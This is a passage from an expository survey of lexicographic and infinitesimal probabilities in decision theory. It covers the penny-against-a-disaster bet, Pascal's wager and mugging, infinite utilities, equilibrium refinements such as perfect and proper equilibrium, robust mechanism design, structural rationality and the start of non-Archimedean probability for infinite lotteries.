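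The agent can also rank acts given any event S, because the conditional list of measures she uses for updating represents her conditional preferences. At least one measure always remains on this list. The measures she discards assign S probability zero, so they cannot distinguish between acts that agree outside S.

Blume and colleagues define admissibility by comparing utilities in each state, because a definition based only on the agent's preferences would be too weak. It would require her to prefer x to y whenever she thinks x at least as good given each state and better given some state. This follows from order and independence, so even the agent of the standard theory satisfies it. If she gives probability zero to a coin landing on its edge, she is indifferent between a dollar and nothing given that state, so she doesn't count the dollar as better there.

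The axioms for a ranked list without Savage-null states also give an infinitesimal version of the theorem. In this version, utilities are real numbers, and a single measure gives every state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. If two measures represent the same preferences, the probabilities they give each state differ by at most an infinitesimal.

### Other foundations for the rule

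Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, starts from decision trees, which combine the agent's choices with chance moves whose probabilities are given. He assumes that her behavior is defined in every finite tree whose chance moves all have positive probability, that she chooses the same way at a given point whether the tree starts there or earlier, and that the probabilities of the final consequences alone can explain her choices. He then derives order and independence, which Blume and colleagues assume.

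If the chances can be infinitesimal, these assumptions aren't enough, because many rankings that satisfy independence don't reflect the fact that ε is infinitely small. Hammond adds a refinement axiom. If the probabilities in an ordinary tree change by infinitesimal amounts, the agent must choose from among the options she was willing to choose before the change. Adding this axiom and an Archimedean condition for trees with real probabilities leads to maximizing expected utility with infinitesimals, which is again equivalent to a lexicographic rule.

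*Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) offers what it calls a first step toward a fully general foundation. It defines an event as null only relative to a larger event. The longer-term aim is to derive the lexicographic order from the hierarchy of events this definition creates.

### A penny against a disaster

Infinitesimal probabilities affect an agent's choice between acts only when the acts tie on the ordinary part of her expected utility. The 1991 theorem implies this, and Hammond's refinement axiom makes it explicit.

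The die agent would accept a bet in which she wins one cent if the die lands on a face and loses everything she owns if it lands on an edge, because the face measure gives the bet an expected value of one cent. She would accept even if the loss were her life or the lives of everyone in her city, as long as its utility was finite. An agent who gave the edges a probability of one in a million would refuse the bet if the loss were more than about $10,000.

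The ranked list looks like a poor model of caution. The die agent would take a free precaution against the die landing on an edge but wouldn't pay a cent for one. An agent who follows the standard theory and gives edges probability zero wouldn't pay either, so the ranked list makes the die agent more careful only about free precautions.

Even that improvement might never matter. One participant in the forum discussion *Is there a coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that two options would almost never have exactly equal expected utilities at the first level, and that any difference there outweighs everything at the lower levels. Thinking about the lower levels also takes effort, so an agent with lexicographic preferences would do better to change herself into one that ignores them.

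The claim that ties almost never happen seems wrong, because any two acts that differ only on an infinitely unlikely event tie at the first level. For example, a bet on face 1 and a bet on "face 1 or any edge" tie because they pay the same on every face, which requires no coincidence. But the point about effort is a good one. If comparing two acts on the edges leaves the agent even slightly worse off when the die lands on a face, she would rather pick one at random, so her choices are admissible only if thinking about them takes no effort.

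The first of two replies to the charge of recklessness is that the agent is only acting on what she believes. By the prize test, thinking an edge landing infinitely less likely than a face landing means preferring a small gain on a face to any finite gain on an edge, and accepting any finite loss on an edge to avoid a small loss on a face. A modeller who finds her choice appalling probably thinks that edge landings have a small real probability, and should put that in the model.

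The other reply is that ignoring remote possibilities can be sensible. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss Nick Bostrom's story of a mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and gives the promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If he gave the promise an infinitesimal probability, no finite number of days would persuade him.

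Some philosophers get the same result by treating very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson report Kosonen's argument that someone who does this can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The lexicographic agent doesn't round any probabilities down, and her preferences satisfy order and independence.

But this protection covers only possibilities that the agent really thinks are infinitely unlikely. Hájek and Jackson also describe a warlord with a medicine that could save millions of lives, who will release it if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is very unlikely, but paying seems reasonable. Putting snow in a lower tier to avoid being exploited by muggers would be a mistake, because people have ordinary evidence about the weather. They also have ordinary evidence about most disasters that they insure against or plan for,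 so those don't belong in a lower tier either.

### Putting the infinite gap in the utilities

A modeller who wants an agent to avoid disaster above all else can make the disaster infinitely bad instead of infinitely unlikely. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) shows how this arises when we drop the Archimedean condition entirely for lotteries over a finite set of consequences. The agent then has a ranked list of utility functions instead of a ranked list of probability measures.

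In an example from John Chipman, the first utility function assigns 0 to ruin and 1 to every other level of wealth. The second depends on the agent's final wealth. She minimizes the probability of ruin and considers her expected wealth only when two gambles carry the same risk of ruin. This reverses the die agent's priorities. Even a one-in-a-trillion difference in the risk of ruin outweighs any difference in expected wealth.

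Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply a similar idea to sequences of decisions, with AI safety in mind. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of a particular unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one. In their example, an agent takes the safer of two routes even though the other offers a larger reward, and goes for the larger reward only when the routes are equally safe. They prove that if the agent discounts the future, some fixed, non-random rule for choosing an action in each state is best from every starting point. Such a rule may not exist if the agent instead maximizes reward subject to a limit on risk.

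Giving up the Archimedean condition doesn't make decisions over time unmanageable, but it does mean that safety determines almost every choice. Someone with Chipman's preferences who thought that crossing the road carried any extra risk of ruin would never cross it to earn more money. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the agent can't trade one goal for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

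Maximin, another cautious rule, uses no probabilities. It compares acts by their worst outcomes, so it rejects the penny bet, but it can rank a weakly dominated act equal to the act that dominates it. The protective criterion, which Blume and colleagues also describe, corrects this by comparing worst outcomes only in states where the acts differ. If x pays 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states, and y pays 30, 40, 10 and 70, maximin ranks them equally, since the worst outcome of each is 10. They differ only in the second and fourth states, where the worst outcome is 50 for x and 40 for y, so the protective criterion ranks x higher. Like maximin, it rejects the penny bet however unlikely an edge is, and would reject almost any bet with a possible loss. It seems better suited to people who can't judge likelihoods at all than to the die agent, who can.

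### Infinite utilities

The conclusion that an infinitely unlikely disaster can only break ties assumes that the disaster's utility is finite. If utilities can be infinite, a large enough loss offsets the infinitesimal probability.

| Utility lost if the die lands on an edge | Reduction in expected utility | Whether the agent accepts one cent on a face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any real number M | Mε, which is infinitesimal | Yes |
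| k/ε, for a positive real number k | k | Only if k is less than 0.01 |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε, which is infinite | No, and no finite payment on a face would change her mind |

A ranked list of measures with real-valued utilities can't represent the last two rows. For those, we need a number system in which we can multiply infinitesimals by infinite quantities, such as the hyperreals or John Conway's surreal numbers. The surreals include the real numbers, an infinite number ω larger than every natural number, and its reciprocal 1/ω. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, warn that combining hyperreal probabilities with standard utilities "may lead to sub-optimal results", and point to theories in which utilities are non-Archimedean too.

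Using the ordinary symbol ∞ as a utility can make unequal bets look equal, because halving ∞ or adding a finite amount to it still gives ∞. Chen and Rubio consider three bets on a fair coin. Each pays ∞ on heads, and on tails they pay 10,000, nothing and −10,000 respectively. The first bet weakly dominates the others, but all three have an expected utility of ∞. Maximizing expected utility can therefore violate admissibility even when no state has probability zero. If heads pays the infinite number ω instead, the bets are worth ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000, which puts them in the right order.

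Pascal's wager is the argument that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should live as a believer, because salvation is infinitely good and the costs are finite. Hájek objects that if salvation has utility ∞, a person could just as well toss a coin to decide whether to believe, or believe only if they win a lottery with a million tickets. All these strategies have infinite expected utility, because a small chance of ∞ is worth as much as a large one. If salvation instead has utility ω, an infinite number that gets smaller when multiplied by a probability below 1, the coin toss and the lottery are worth less than believing outright.

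Infinite utility also violates the Archimedean condition for real probabilities. As Hájek and Jackson explain, a person who prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing prefers any positive real chance of salvation to the dollar, but prefers the dollar when the chance is zero, so no real chance makes the two equally good. If salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, however, a 1/ω chance of salvation is worth exactly a dollar. Chen and Rubio prove an expected utility theorem for finitely many outcomes using a version of the condition that allows surreal probabilities in mixtures.

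The same arithmetic lets a skeptic resist the wager without giving God probability zero. Say salvation is worth ω, an ordinary life is worth 10 and a religious life is worth 8 if there is no God. If the skeptic gives God a probability of 1/ω, the religious life is worth

ω × 1/ω + 8(1 − 1/ω) = 9 − 8/ω,

which is less than 10 by more than an infinitesimal. If an unbeliever's life has the same finite value whether or not God exists, the skeptic should decline the wager. But if salvation is worth ω², the religious life has infinite expected utility and the wager succeeds again. As Hájek and Jackson report, Wenmackers reaches the general conclusion that the wager does better the larger the infinite utility is relative to the infinitesimal probability.

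The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* suggest that someone might assign God an infinitesimal probability because there may be infinitely many possible gods to consider. Wenmackers (2018) notes in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal’s Wager?* that Pascal anticipated infinitesimal probabilities and rejected them, for reasons that aren't entirely clear. She also asks whether human beings can have infinitesimal degrees of belief.

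Several possible gods cause problems even with ordinary probabilities. Chen and Rubio imagine that Zeus rewards his followers with ω and gives everyone else −ω, Athena rewards everyone with ω, and Apollo rewards atheists with ω and gives everyone else −ω. If there are no gods, every life is worth 100.

| Probability of Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Following Zeus | Being an atheist |
| --- | --- | --- |
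| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The best choice depends on the probabilities, so the wager no longer justifies religion independently of the evidence. If Apollo's reward to atheists belongs to a much higher order of infinity than anything Zeus offers, atheism is the better choice even when Apollo has a probability of only 0.1. If Apollo's probability is infinitesimal and exactly cancels his infinite reward, Zeus is the better choice again.

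These results show why infinite utilities are hard to use in a model. With finite utilities, the agent makes the same choices whether we give the edges a total probability of ε, 1,000ε or √ε, because the faces take priority over the edges in all three cases. But if a disaster on an edge has a utility of −1/ε, it lowers expected utility by 1, 1,000 or an infinite amount, respectively. So we can't work out how the agent should respond to infinite stakes from her choices between finite ones. Unless she has views about infinite stakes that determine the ratio, the answer depends on the modeller's choice of infinitesimal.

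### Ruling out null events altogether

If we keep the full Archimedean condition and use the stronger state independence axiom, the agent has a single real-valued measure that is positive in every state. She satisfies admissibility and has conditional preferences given every possible event. If utility equals money, every bet has an exact price. She takes precautions against disasters on an edge whenever the stakes justify them.

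For one person betting on a die or deciding whether to insure a house, a real probability seems better than a ranked list. It makes her vulnerable to a mugger who promises a large enough reward, but so does any other real probability she holds. A modeller who knows the largest possible stakes can also set the edge probability accordingly.

Blume and colleagues reject this alternative because players in many equilibria of games are certain what the others will do, and a player who gives every action a positive real probability can't be certain. With a ranked list of probability measures, her first measure can give probability 1 to the action she expects, while later measures still lead her to prefer a strategy that does better against the actions she doesn't expect.

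## Planning for surprises and playing games

A plan has to cover every point the planner might reach, including points she is certain she won't reach. In Hammond's one-person example, with probability 1 the planner receives a payoff of 1, and with probability 0 she gets to choose between 2 and 0. The plan to choose 2 and the plan to choose 0 both have an expected utility of 1, so the standard theory permits either. Yet nobody who faced the choice would take 0. To reject that plan in advance, she needs a preference between the two plans conditional on the choice arising.

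Hammond earlier suggested cutting branches with probability zero out of the tree and leaving any choice on them until it arises. That seems reasonable when the agent is on her own, since she loses nothing by waiting. It doesn't work in a game, where another player's choice may depend on what she would do at a point that neither expects to reach.

### After an unexpected move

In Hammond's two-player version, Ann can stop, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or she can let Bob choose between 2 each and 0 each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, Ann lets Bob choose and he picks 2. In another, Ann stops because Bob's strategy is to pick 0. Picking 0 would be absurd, but having that strategy doesn't lower Bob's payoff, because Ann stops and he never has to carry it out.

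Selten's 1965 remedy was to require the strategies to be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be a game by itself. Bob must then pick 2. This works when a surprised player knows exactly what has happened, but sometimes he has to guess.

Suppose Ann can go Out, Left or Right. If she doesn't go Out, Bob learns only that, and he gets 1 for correctly guessing which way she went. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

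| Ann's move | Bob guesses Left | Bob guesses Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Left | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In one equilibrium, Ann goes Right and Bob guesses Right. In another, she goes Out because Bob would guess Left if she didn't. His guess makes sense if, on learning that she hadn't gone Out, he would think Left at least as likely as Right. But he was certain that she would go Out, so the ratio formula gives him no probabilities for Left and Right conditional on her not going Out.

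Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, specifies each player's beliefs as well as their strategy, and requires the strategy to be best at every point given those beliefs. The beliefs after a surprise must come from mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. Say Ann means to go Out but goes Left by mistake with probability δ and Right with probability δ². By Bayes' rule, Bob's probability for Left is

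δ/(δ + δ²) = 1/(1 + δ),

which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Bob should guess Left, so Ann is right to go Out. If we swap the two probabilities, Bob should guess Right and Ann should go Right, so the equilibrium collapses. Sequential equilibrium accepts it anyway, because at least one pattern of mistakes supports it. The requirement has more force when several players see the same unexpected move, since they must all explain it by the same pattern of mistakes.

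Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, prove that vanishing mistakes and ranked lists of measures are interchangeable in finite games. To turn a list of three measures into mistakes, we mix them:

(1 − r₁)μ₁ + r₁[(1 − r₂)μ₂ + r₂μ₃].

For any finite set of acts, small enough values of r₁ and r₂ preserve all the list's strict preferences, as small positive probabilities did for the die. Conversely, any sequence of measures on finitely many states has a subsequence that we can write as such a mixture, with the weights shrinking to zero. The mistakes in Ann's game correspond to the list Out, Left, Right.

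### Perfect and proper equilibrium

In a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a ranked list of probability measures over what the others will do. The first measure must match the others' strategies, and every action a player's strategy gives positive probability must be best given that player's list. These conditions alone allow the same strategies as Nash equilibrium, since a list may contain only one measure. Blume and colleagues show that if every action must also have positive probability somewhere in the list, the two-player equilibria are exactly Selten's perfect equilibria of 1975. In these, each strategy is still a best reply when the other player makes mistakes, for some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero.

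The following game shows what the later measures do. Ann and Bob each choose, at the same time, whether to trust the other or guard against them.

| | Bob guards | Bob trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann guards | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Ann trusts | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to trust, since neither gains by switching to guarding. But guarding weakly dominates trusting. If Ann's first measure gives probability 1 to Bob trusting, both of her actions are worth 2. Her second measure must give some positive probability q to Bob guarding. Under that measure, guarding is worth 2 − q and trusting is worth 2 − 2q, so she guards. Bob reasons the same way, so the only perfect equilibrium is for both to guard.

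Ann and Bob end up with 1 each instead of 2, so the refinement can leave players worse off. An infinitesimal doubt is enough to rule out the better equilibrium because Ann gains nothing by trusting, whatever Bob does. If she gained even a cent from mutual trust, that equilibrium would survive.

Blume and colleagues explain that players in a sequential equilibrium use their later beliefs only after a surprise. Neither player here can observe a surprise before choosing, so sequential equilibrium allows both to trust.

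Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires costly mistakes to be much less likely than cheap ones. In terms of lists, if Bob strictly prefers one of his actions to another, Ann must think it infinitely more likely. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a symmetric game, shown here with new names for the actions and only Ann's payoffs:

| Ann's action | Bob plays Low | Bob plays Middle | Bob plays High |
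| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The equilibrium in which both players play Low is not perfect, because Middle weakly dominates Low. The equilibrium in which both play Middle is perfect, with each player's beliefs about the other given by the list Middle, Low, High. Middle and High both yield 2 against Middle, and the possibility of Low breaks the tie in favor of Middle. But under this list, Bob believes that Ann is infinitely more likely to play Low than High, although under her first measure Low would reduce her payoff by 1 and High would not reduce it. If he reverses the order of Low and High, he prefers High to Middle. Only the equilibrium in which both play High is proper.

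Tiers sometimes have to overlap. Suppose Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left, Center or Right. Top is better for Ann than Bottom by 2 if Bob plays Left, worse by 2 if he plays Center, and better by 1 if he plays Right. In the only equilibrium, Bob plays Left and Center with equal probability and never plays Right. Ann also mixes, which she will do only if she is indifferent between Top and Bottom. If her second measure covered only Right, she would strictly prefer Top. A second measure with 1/3 on Center and 2/3 on Right keeps her indifferent, since −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, but it puts Center in both tiers.

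### Finding a reason for a surprise

The equilibrium in which Ann goes Out is proper as well as perfect. If Bob would guess Left, Ann gets 1 from going Left and 0 from going Right, so Left is the smaller mistake and Bob is right to expect it.

But Bob might doubt that it was a mistake. Ann could have had 2 for certain, and Left never gives her more than 1. Her only good reason to give up the 2 is to go Right and hope for 3. Bob should therefore guess Right, and if Ann expects this, she should go Right. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

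*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) uses infinitesimal probabilities to combine this reasoning with caution. A player cautiously believes that the others' strategies belong to some set if she thinks each strategy in the set is infinitely more likely than everything outside it. This requires more than being almost certain. If Bob gives Left an infinitesimal probability ε, Right ε² and Out the rest, he is almost certain that Ann will play "Out or Right", but he doesn't cautiously believe it, because Right is less likely than Left.

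The solution proceeds in steps. Players first give every strategy of the others a positive probability, possibly an infinitesimal one, and keep only strategies that are best under some such beliefs. This removes Left for Ann. At the second step, each player must cautiously believe that the others are using the remaining strategies, until the evidence rules those strategies out. Bob must therefore think Right infinitely more likely than Left, so he guesses Right. At the third step, Ann goes Right. If a move contradicts the latest step, a player falls back on the most sophisticated account of the others' behavior that still fits.

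De Vito proves that this procedure leaves the same strategies at every step as repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies. It also agrees with an earlier definition by Heifetz and colleagues that uses real-valued conditional probabilities, so the infinitesimals don't change the predictions. They allow a player's beliefs at a later step to satisfy all the earlier requirements too, which real-valued beliefs may not do. A real-valued measure can make one set of strategies infinitely more likely than another only by giving the other set probability zero, which conflicts with the first step's requirement that every strategy be possible.

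Whether Bob should look for a reason behind Ann's surprising move depends on how she came to make it. Forward induction seems right if she is experienced and chose slowly. If she pressed the wrong button, Bob learns nothing about her intentions, and sequential equilibrium fits better because it models surprises as mistakes with vanishing probability.

### Putting the worst case first

The die agent was reckless because its ranked list put disasters in a low tier. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, reverses the order for a designer of product menus or auctions who doesn't know how much buyers value what is for sale. Maximin often leaves such a designer with many tied designs, including weakly dominated ones.

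Kambhampati breaks the ties in the same ways as the equilibrium refinements. The designer's first measure covers only the worst cases, and using that measure alone is equivalent to maximin. A perfectly robust design must also be best for a list of measures in which every case has positive probability under at least one measure. A properly robust design must be best for a list in which more harmful cases come earlier.

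In one example, a buyer of type θ values quality q at θq, and providing it costs the seller q²/2. The efficient quality for type θ, which maximizes value minus cost, is therefore θ. If the types are 1 and 2, a seller who maximizes the minimum profit can offer type 2 any quality from 1 to 3, but perfect robustness requires the efficient quality, 2.

With three types, perfect robustness isn't enough. Let the types be 1, 2 and 3. The seller has to price the menu so that no type prefers an offer meant for another, which leads to these profits:

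| Qualities for types 1, 2 and 3 | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Giving type 2 a worse product lets the seller charge type 3 more. A seller who considers the types in the order 1, 3, 2 chooses the second menu, which is perfectly robust. But type 3 is the most profitable buyer, so a cautious seller has no reason to consider it before type 2. Properly robust sellers use the order 1, 2, 3 and choose the efficient menu. Kambhampati proves that properly robust sellers choose the efficient menu for any finite number of types, and that properly robust auctions are also efficient.

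The result doesn't extend to every setting. When a firm sells a public good, which all agents use once it exists, the properly robust design may lead to the good being produced far too rarely. If the number of agents grows and the cost per agent stays the same, the good has an appreciable chance of being produced only when nearly everyone values it highly.

These lists are better understood as an order of priority for someone who has no sales records. They don't have to describe what the designer believes. A seller whose sales records show that most customers are of type 3 would lose money by treating them as infinitely unlikely.

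### Structural rationality

A ranked list requires an agent to compare every pair of surprises, even pairs on which she has no opinion. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, avoids this with a rule called structural rationality, under which the agent chooses in advance using only her beliefs given each event she might observe.

In one example, a car manufacturer in the early 2000s can research battery cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. It is virtually certain that neither technology is viable. A subsidy covers some or all of the cost of the first research project. If the firm has to pay even a small part itself, it does no research, however profitable a success would be. If the subsidy covers the full cost, the firm prefers researching either technology to doing no research.

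Suppose the firm also believes that if one technology turns out to be viable, the other certainly isn't. Then, before doing any research, it prefers the plan "research batteries and sell battery cars if they work" to the plan "research batteries and, if they work, pay to research fuel cells too". An ordinary expected utility maximizer would be indifferent, because the plans differ only if batteries work, which has probability zero.

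But the firm can't rank research on batteries against research on fuel cells. Under Siniscalchi's rule, it prefers act f to act g if f eventually has the higher expected utility along every sequence of ordinary probability measures that satisfies two conditions. Each measure must give every observable event positive probability, and the conditional probabilities must approach the firm's beliefs. One such sequence gives success with batteries probability 1/n and success with fuel cells probability 1/n². Another swaps these probabilities. Research on batteries eventually has the higher expected utility along the first sequence, and research on fuel cells does along the second, even if one success would be a thousand times as profitable as the other.

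Different conditional beliefs can determine which technology the firm prefers. Suppose that if batteries are viable, fuel cells have a 1/2 chance of being viable too, and that if fuel cells are viable, batteries certainly are. Batteries are then twice as likely to be viable as fuel cells, because both are viable in half of the cases where batteries are and in all of the cases where fuel cells are. If the profits are equal, the firm prefers batteries.

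Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper with the same title, states the rule in terms of ranked lists. The agent prefers f to g exactly when f is preferred under every ranked list that produces her conditional beliefs, so she doesn't have to decide which of those lists is hers.

The same preferences reveal the firm's beliefs about surprises before any surprise occurs. Suppose the firm chooses between a prize of 1 if both technologies are viable and a prize of q if batteries are viable. These bets differ only if batteries are viable, so the firm prefers the first if the probability it assigns to fuel cells being viable, given that batteries are, is more than q. We can find that probability by varying q. Siniscalchi combines such bets with the real decision by having the firm choose both a research project and a bet at the start. A fair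 lottery then determines whether the firm receives the outcome of the project or of the bet. In a game, players bet on each other's behavior in a similar way.

Myerson's 1986 theory takes the agent's preferences after each event as given, although an experimenter can't observe her choices after both of two mutually exclusive events. Siniscalchi's method needs only choices made at the start. But the bets are worth only an infinitesimal amount at that point, so the slightest effort of answering outweighs them. A forced choice may also look like a preference when she has none. Siniscalchi suggests that letting subjects decline to choose could help with the second problem.

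Structural rationality differs from lexicographic choice even when the agent has beliefs given every possible event. One of the earlier bets pays $1 on face 1, and the other pays $1 on face 2 or any edge. The lexicographic agent thinks the two faces are exactly equally likely, so she prefers the second bet because it also wins on an edge. The structural agent thinks her odds between the faces might be wrong by more than the total probability of an edge, so she doesn't rank the bets. She still prefers a bet on "face 1 or any edge" to one on face 1, since no error in her odds could reverse this.

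Structural rationality also does not always respect weak dominance. In the game of guarding and trusting, the players observe nothing before they choose, so structural rationality reduces to ordinary expected utility, and both players may trust. Structural rationality seems the better model for someone who wants sensible plans after events she might observe and has no view about how those events compare. The lexicographic rule is better if she also wants to avoid every weakly dominated act.

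### Two dice

We can't tell which of two outcomes is more surprising by counting the surprises each involves. In Siniscalchi's 2020 version, Apple would be surprised once if Samsung made a foldable phone and again if Samsung then made a foldable tablet. Apple may still be unable to say whether the tablet is less likely than a foldable phone from Huawei, which would be only one surprise.

The same problem arises when we roll two dice that can land on an edge or a corner. A ranked list leaves out the size of the gaps between tiers, so we can't use it to determine whether two edges are more likely than one corner and one face, but we can determine this with infinitesimal probabilities.

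| Probability of an edge and of a corner on each die | Both land on edges | One corner and one face | More likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε and ε² | ε² | About 2ε² | One corner, by two to one |
| ε and ε³ | ε² | About 2ε³ | Two edges, infinitely |
| ε² and ε³ | ε⁴ | About 2ε³ | One corner, infinitely |

All three rows have the same ranked list for a single die. So a modeller who writes down ε and ε² is making a claim about pairs of dice, and should check it by asking the agent to compare bets on both dice.

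Hammond shows that conditional probabilities leave even simpler questions open. If two independent variables each have their normal value with probability 1, then given that exactly one is abnormal, the probability that it is the first can be anything from 0 to 1. Every value in that range is consistent with the same conditional probabilities for each variable alone, and with the requirement that learning about one variable never changes beliefs about the other.

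Blume and colleagues distinguish three definitions of independence, which are equivalent for ordinary probabilities that are positive everywhere:

- The weakest requires only that the first measure on the list multiplies, so that the probability of each pair of outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. It says nothing about surprises. An agent could believe that if one die lands on an edge, the other always shows face 1.
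- A stronger definition requires her preferences between bets on one die to stay the same whatever she learns about the other.
- The strongest requires that some infinitesimal measure representing her preferences multiplies.

A case with two different dice separates the last two. The agent thinks that die A is infinitely more likely than die B to land on an edge, and that B is infinitely more likely than A to land on a corner. If we multiply infinitesimal probabilities, "A on an edge and B on a corner" must be infinitely more likely than "A on a corner and B on an edge", because both of its factors are infinitely larger. Now suppose that she orders the pairs as follows, from most to least likely, with A's result first:

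face–face, edge–face, face–edge, face–corner, corner–face, edge–edge, corner–edge, edge–corner, corner–corner.

Whatever she learns about one die, she still considers a face the most likely result on the other, then an edge, then a corner. So if outcomes within a tier are equally likely, she satisfies the stronger definition. She doesn't satisfy the strongest, because she considers corner–edge more likely than edge–corner. For dice that don't affect each other, this ranking looks like a mistake, and the strongest definition seems right to exclude it.

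The strongest definition of independence is less obviously right for people, since two opponents who learned the game from the same teacher might well make related mistakes. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that it is demanding and may not be compelling as a principle of individual choice. But in games with three or more players, they need it to characterize perfect and proper equilibrium, along with a single ranked list from which all the players derive their beliefs. If we drop both requirements and still give every action positive probability somewhere in each player's list, we get only the Nash equilibria in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

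Hammond argues for infinitesimals from decision trees. Chance moves at different points in a tree should be independent, because a modeller who thinks one affects another ought to draw that connection in the tree. The probabilities at each point should then determine the probability of every combination of outcomes, as in ordinary probability theory. This requires multiplication, and conditioning requires division, both of which are possible with Hammond's ratios of polynomials in ε.

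He also shows why replacing the probabilities with a ranked list after each step would be a mistake. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio 1 : ε : ε². If we learn that the middle one didn't occur, the others have probabilities 1/(1 + ε²) and ε²/(1 + ε²). A ranked list would show only which is more likely, as it would for a ratio of 1 : ε. The difference between ε² and ε matters when we multiply by the probabilities of another independent event.

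### Options she is certain not to take

So far, each player has had beliefs about what the others will do, but has not needed probabilities for her own actions. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is different. It allows the states to depend on what the agent does, and it values an option A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S),

where the sum is over the states S. As Easwaran notes, this requires a probability for every state given every act the agent could perform. If she is certain that she won't perform A, the ratio formula gives 0/0 and A has no value.

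This is awkward, because her belief that an act would be bad may be what makes her certain she won't do it. Suppose a patient values recovery at 100 and anything else at 0. She thinks she has a 90% chance of recovering if she takes a medicine and a 20% chance if she refuses it. She is certain she will take it, and would explain why by saying that 90 is more than 20. But once she is certain, the formula no longer gives refusing a value of 20.

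Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, brings Jeffrey's theory and Savage's into one framework, but defines conditional probability and conditional desirability only for conditions with nonzero probability. One of his axioms shows why her other attitudes can't fill the gap. If f and g can't both be true,

V(f or g) × P(f or g) = V(f) × P(f) + V(g) × P(g).

When P(f) is zero, V(f) drops out of the equation, so the value of f could be anything.

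We can repair the formula in several ways. If conditional probability is primitive, the patient can assign a probability of 0.2 to recovery given that she refuses. If refusing has an infinitesimal probability ε, and "refuse and recover" has ε/5, the ratio is again 0.2. Either way, refusing is worth 20. Unlike a bet on an edge, refusing differs in value from the alternative by an ordinary amount, because the formula conditions on the option before calculating its value.

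Under these repairs, it matters again why the surprise occurred. Suppose the patient might refuse by a slip, with probability ε², or because she suddenly felt much better, with probability ε. Nearly all of the probability of refusing then comes from cases in which she felt better. If people who feel better recover 95% of the time without the medicine, refusing is worth about 95 and ranks higher under the formula than taking the medicine, even though refusing is a bad choice if she feels ill. She can avoid this result by conditioning on how she feels before comparing the options, provided her model includes her feelings.

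Another repair is to avoid conditioning on acts. Savage's approach does this by describing states that don't depend on what the patient does, such as "she would recover with the medicine but not without it". Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce replace P(S given A) with something like the probability that S would occur if she did A. Neither method divides by the probability of the act or treats a refusal as evidence that she feels better. But the modeller still has to judge how likely she would be to recover if she refused, and her being certain to take the medicine doesn't make that easier.

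## Giving infinitesimal probabilities to infinitely many outcomes

The die has only 26 states, so a ranked list of measures is enough for betting on it. A fair lottery with one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... has no such list. No countably additive real-valued measure can describe the lottery either, because equal probabilities for the tickets would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1.

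Rényi allowed an infinite total, and de Finetti dropped countable additivity, so he could give every ticket probability zero. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers keep the total at 1 and give every ticket a positive infinitesimal probability.

### Building the lottery

Their theory is non-Archimedean probability (NAP), which came up earlier in connection with Popper functions. It keeps the standard rules that the set of all outcomes has probability 1 and that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add. Its other three axioms are:

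- Every set of outcomes has a probability, which belongs to some ordered field containing the real numbers.
- The impossible event has probability 0, and every other event has a positive probability.
- Given any finite set of outcomes, every event has a real probability. An event's unconditional probability is a kind of limit of these real probabilities as the finite set grows.

The last axiom replaces countable additivity. The first axiom does not specify a field because no single field is large enough for every set of outcomes, so NAP builds the field from the outcomes.

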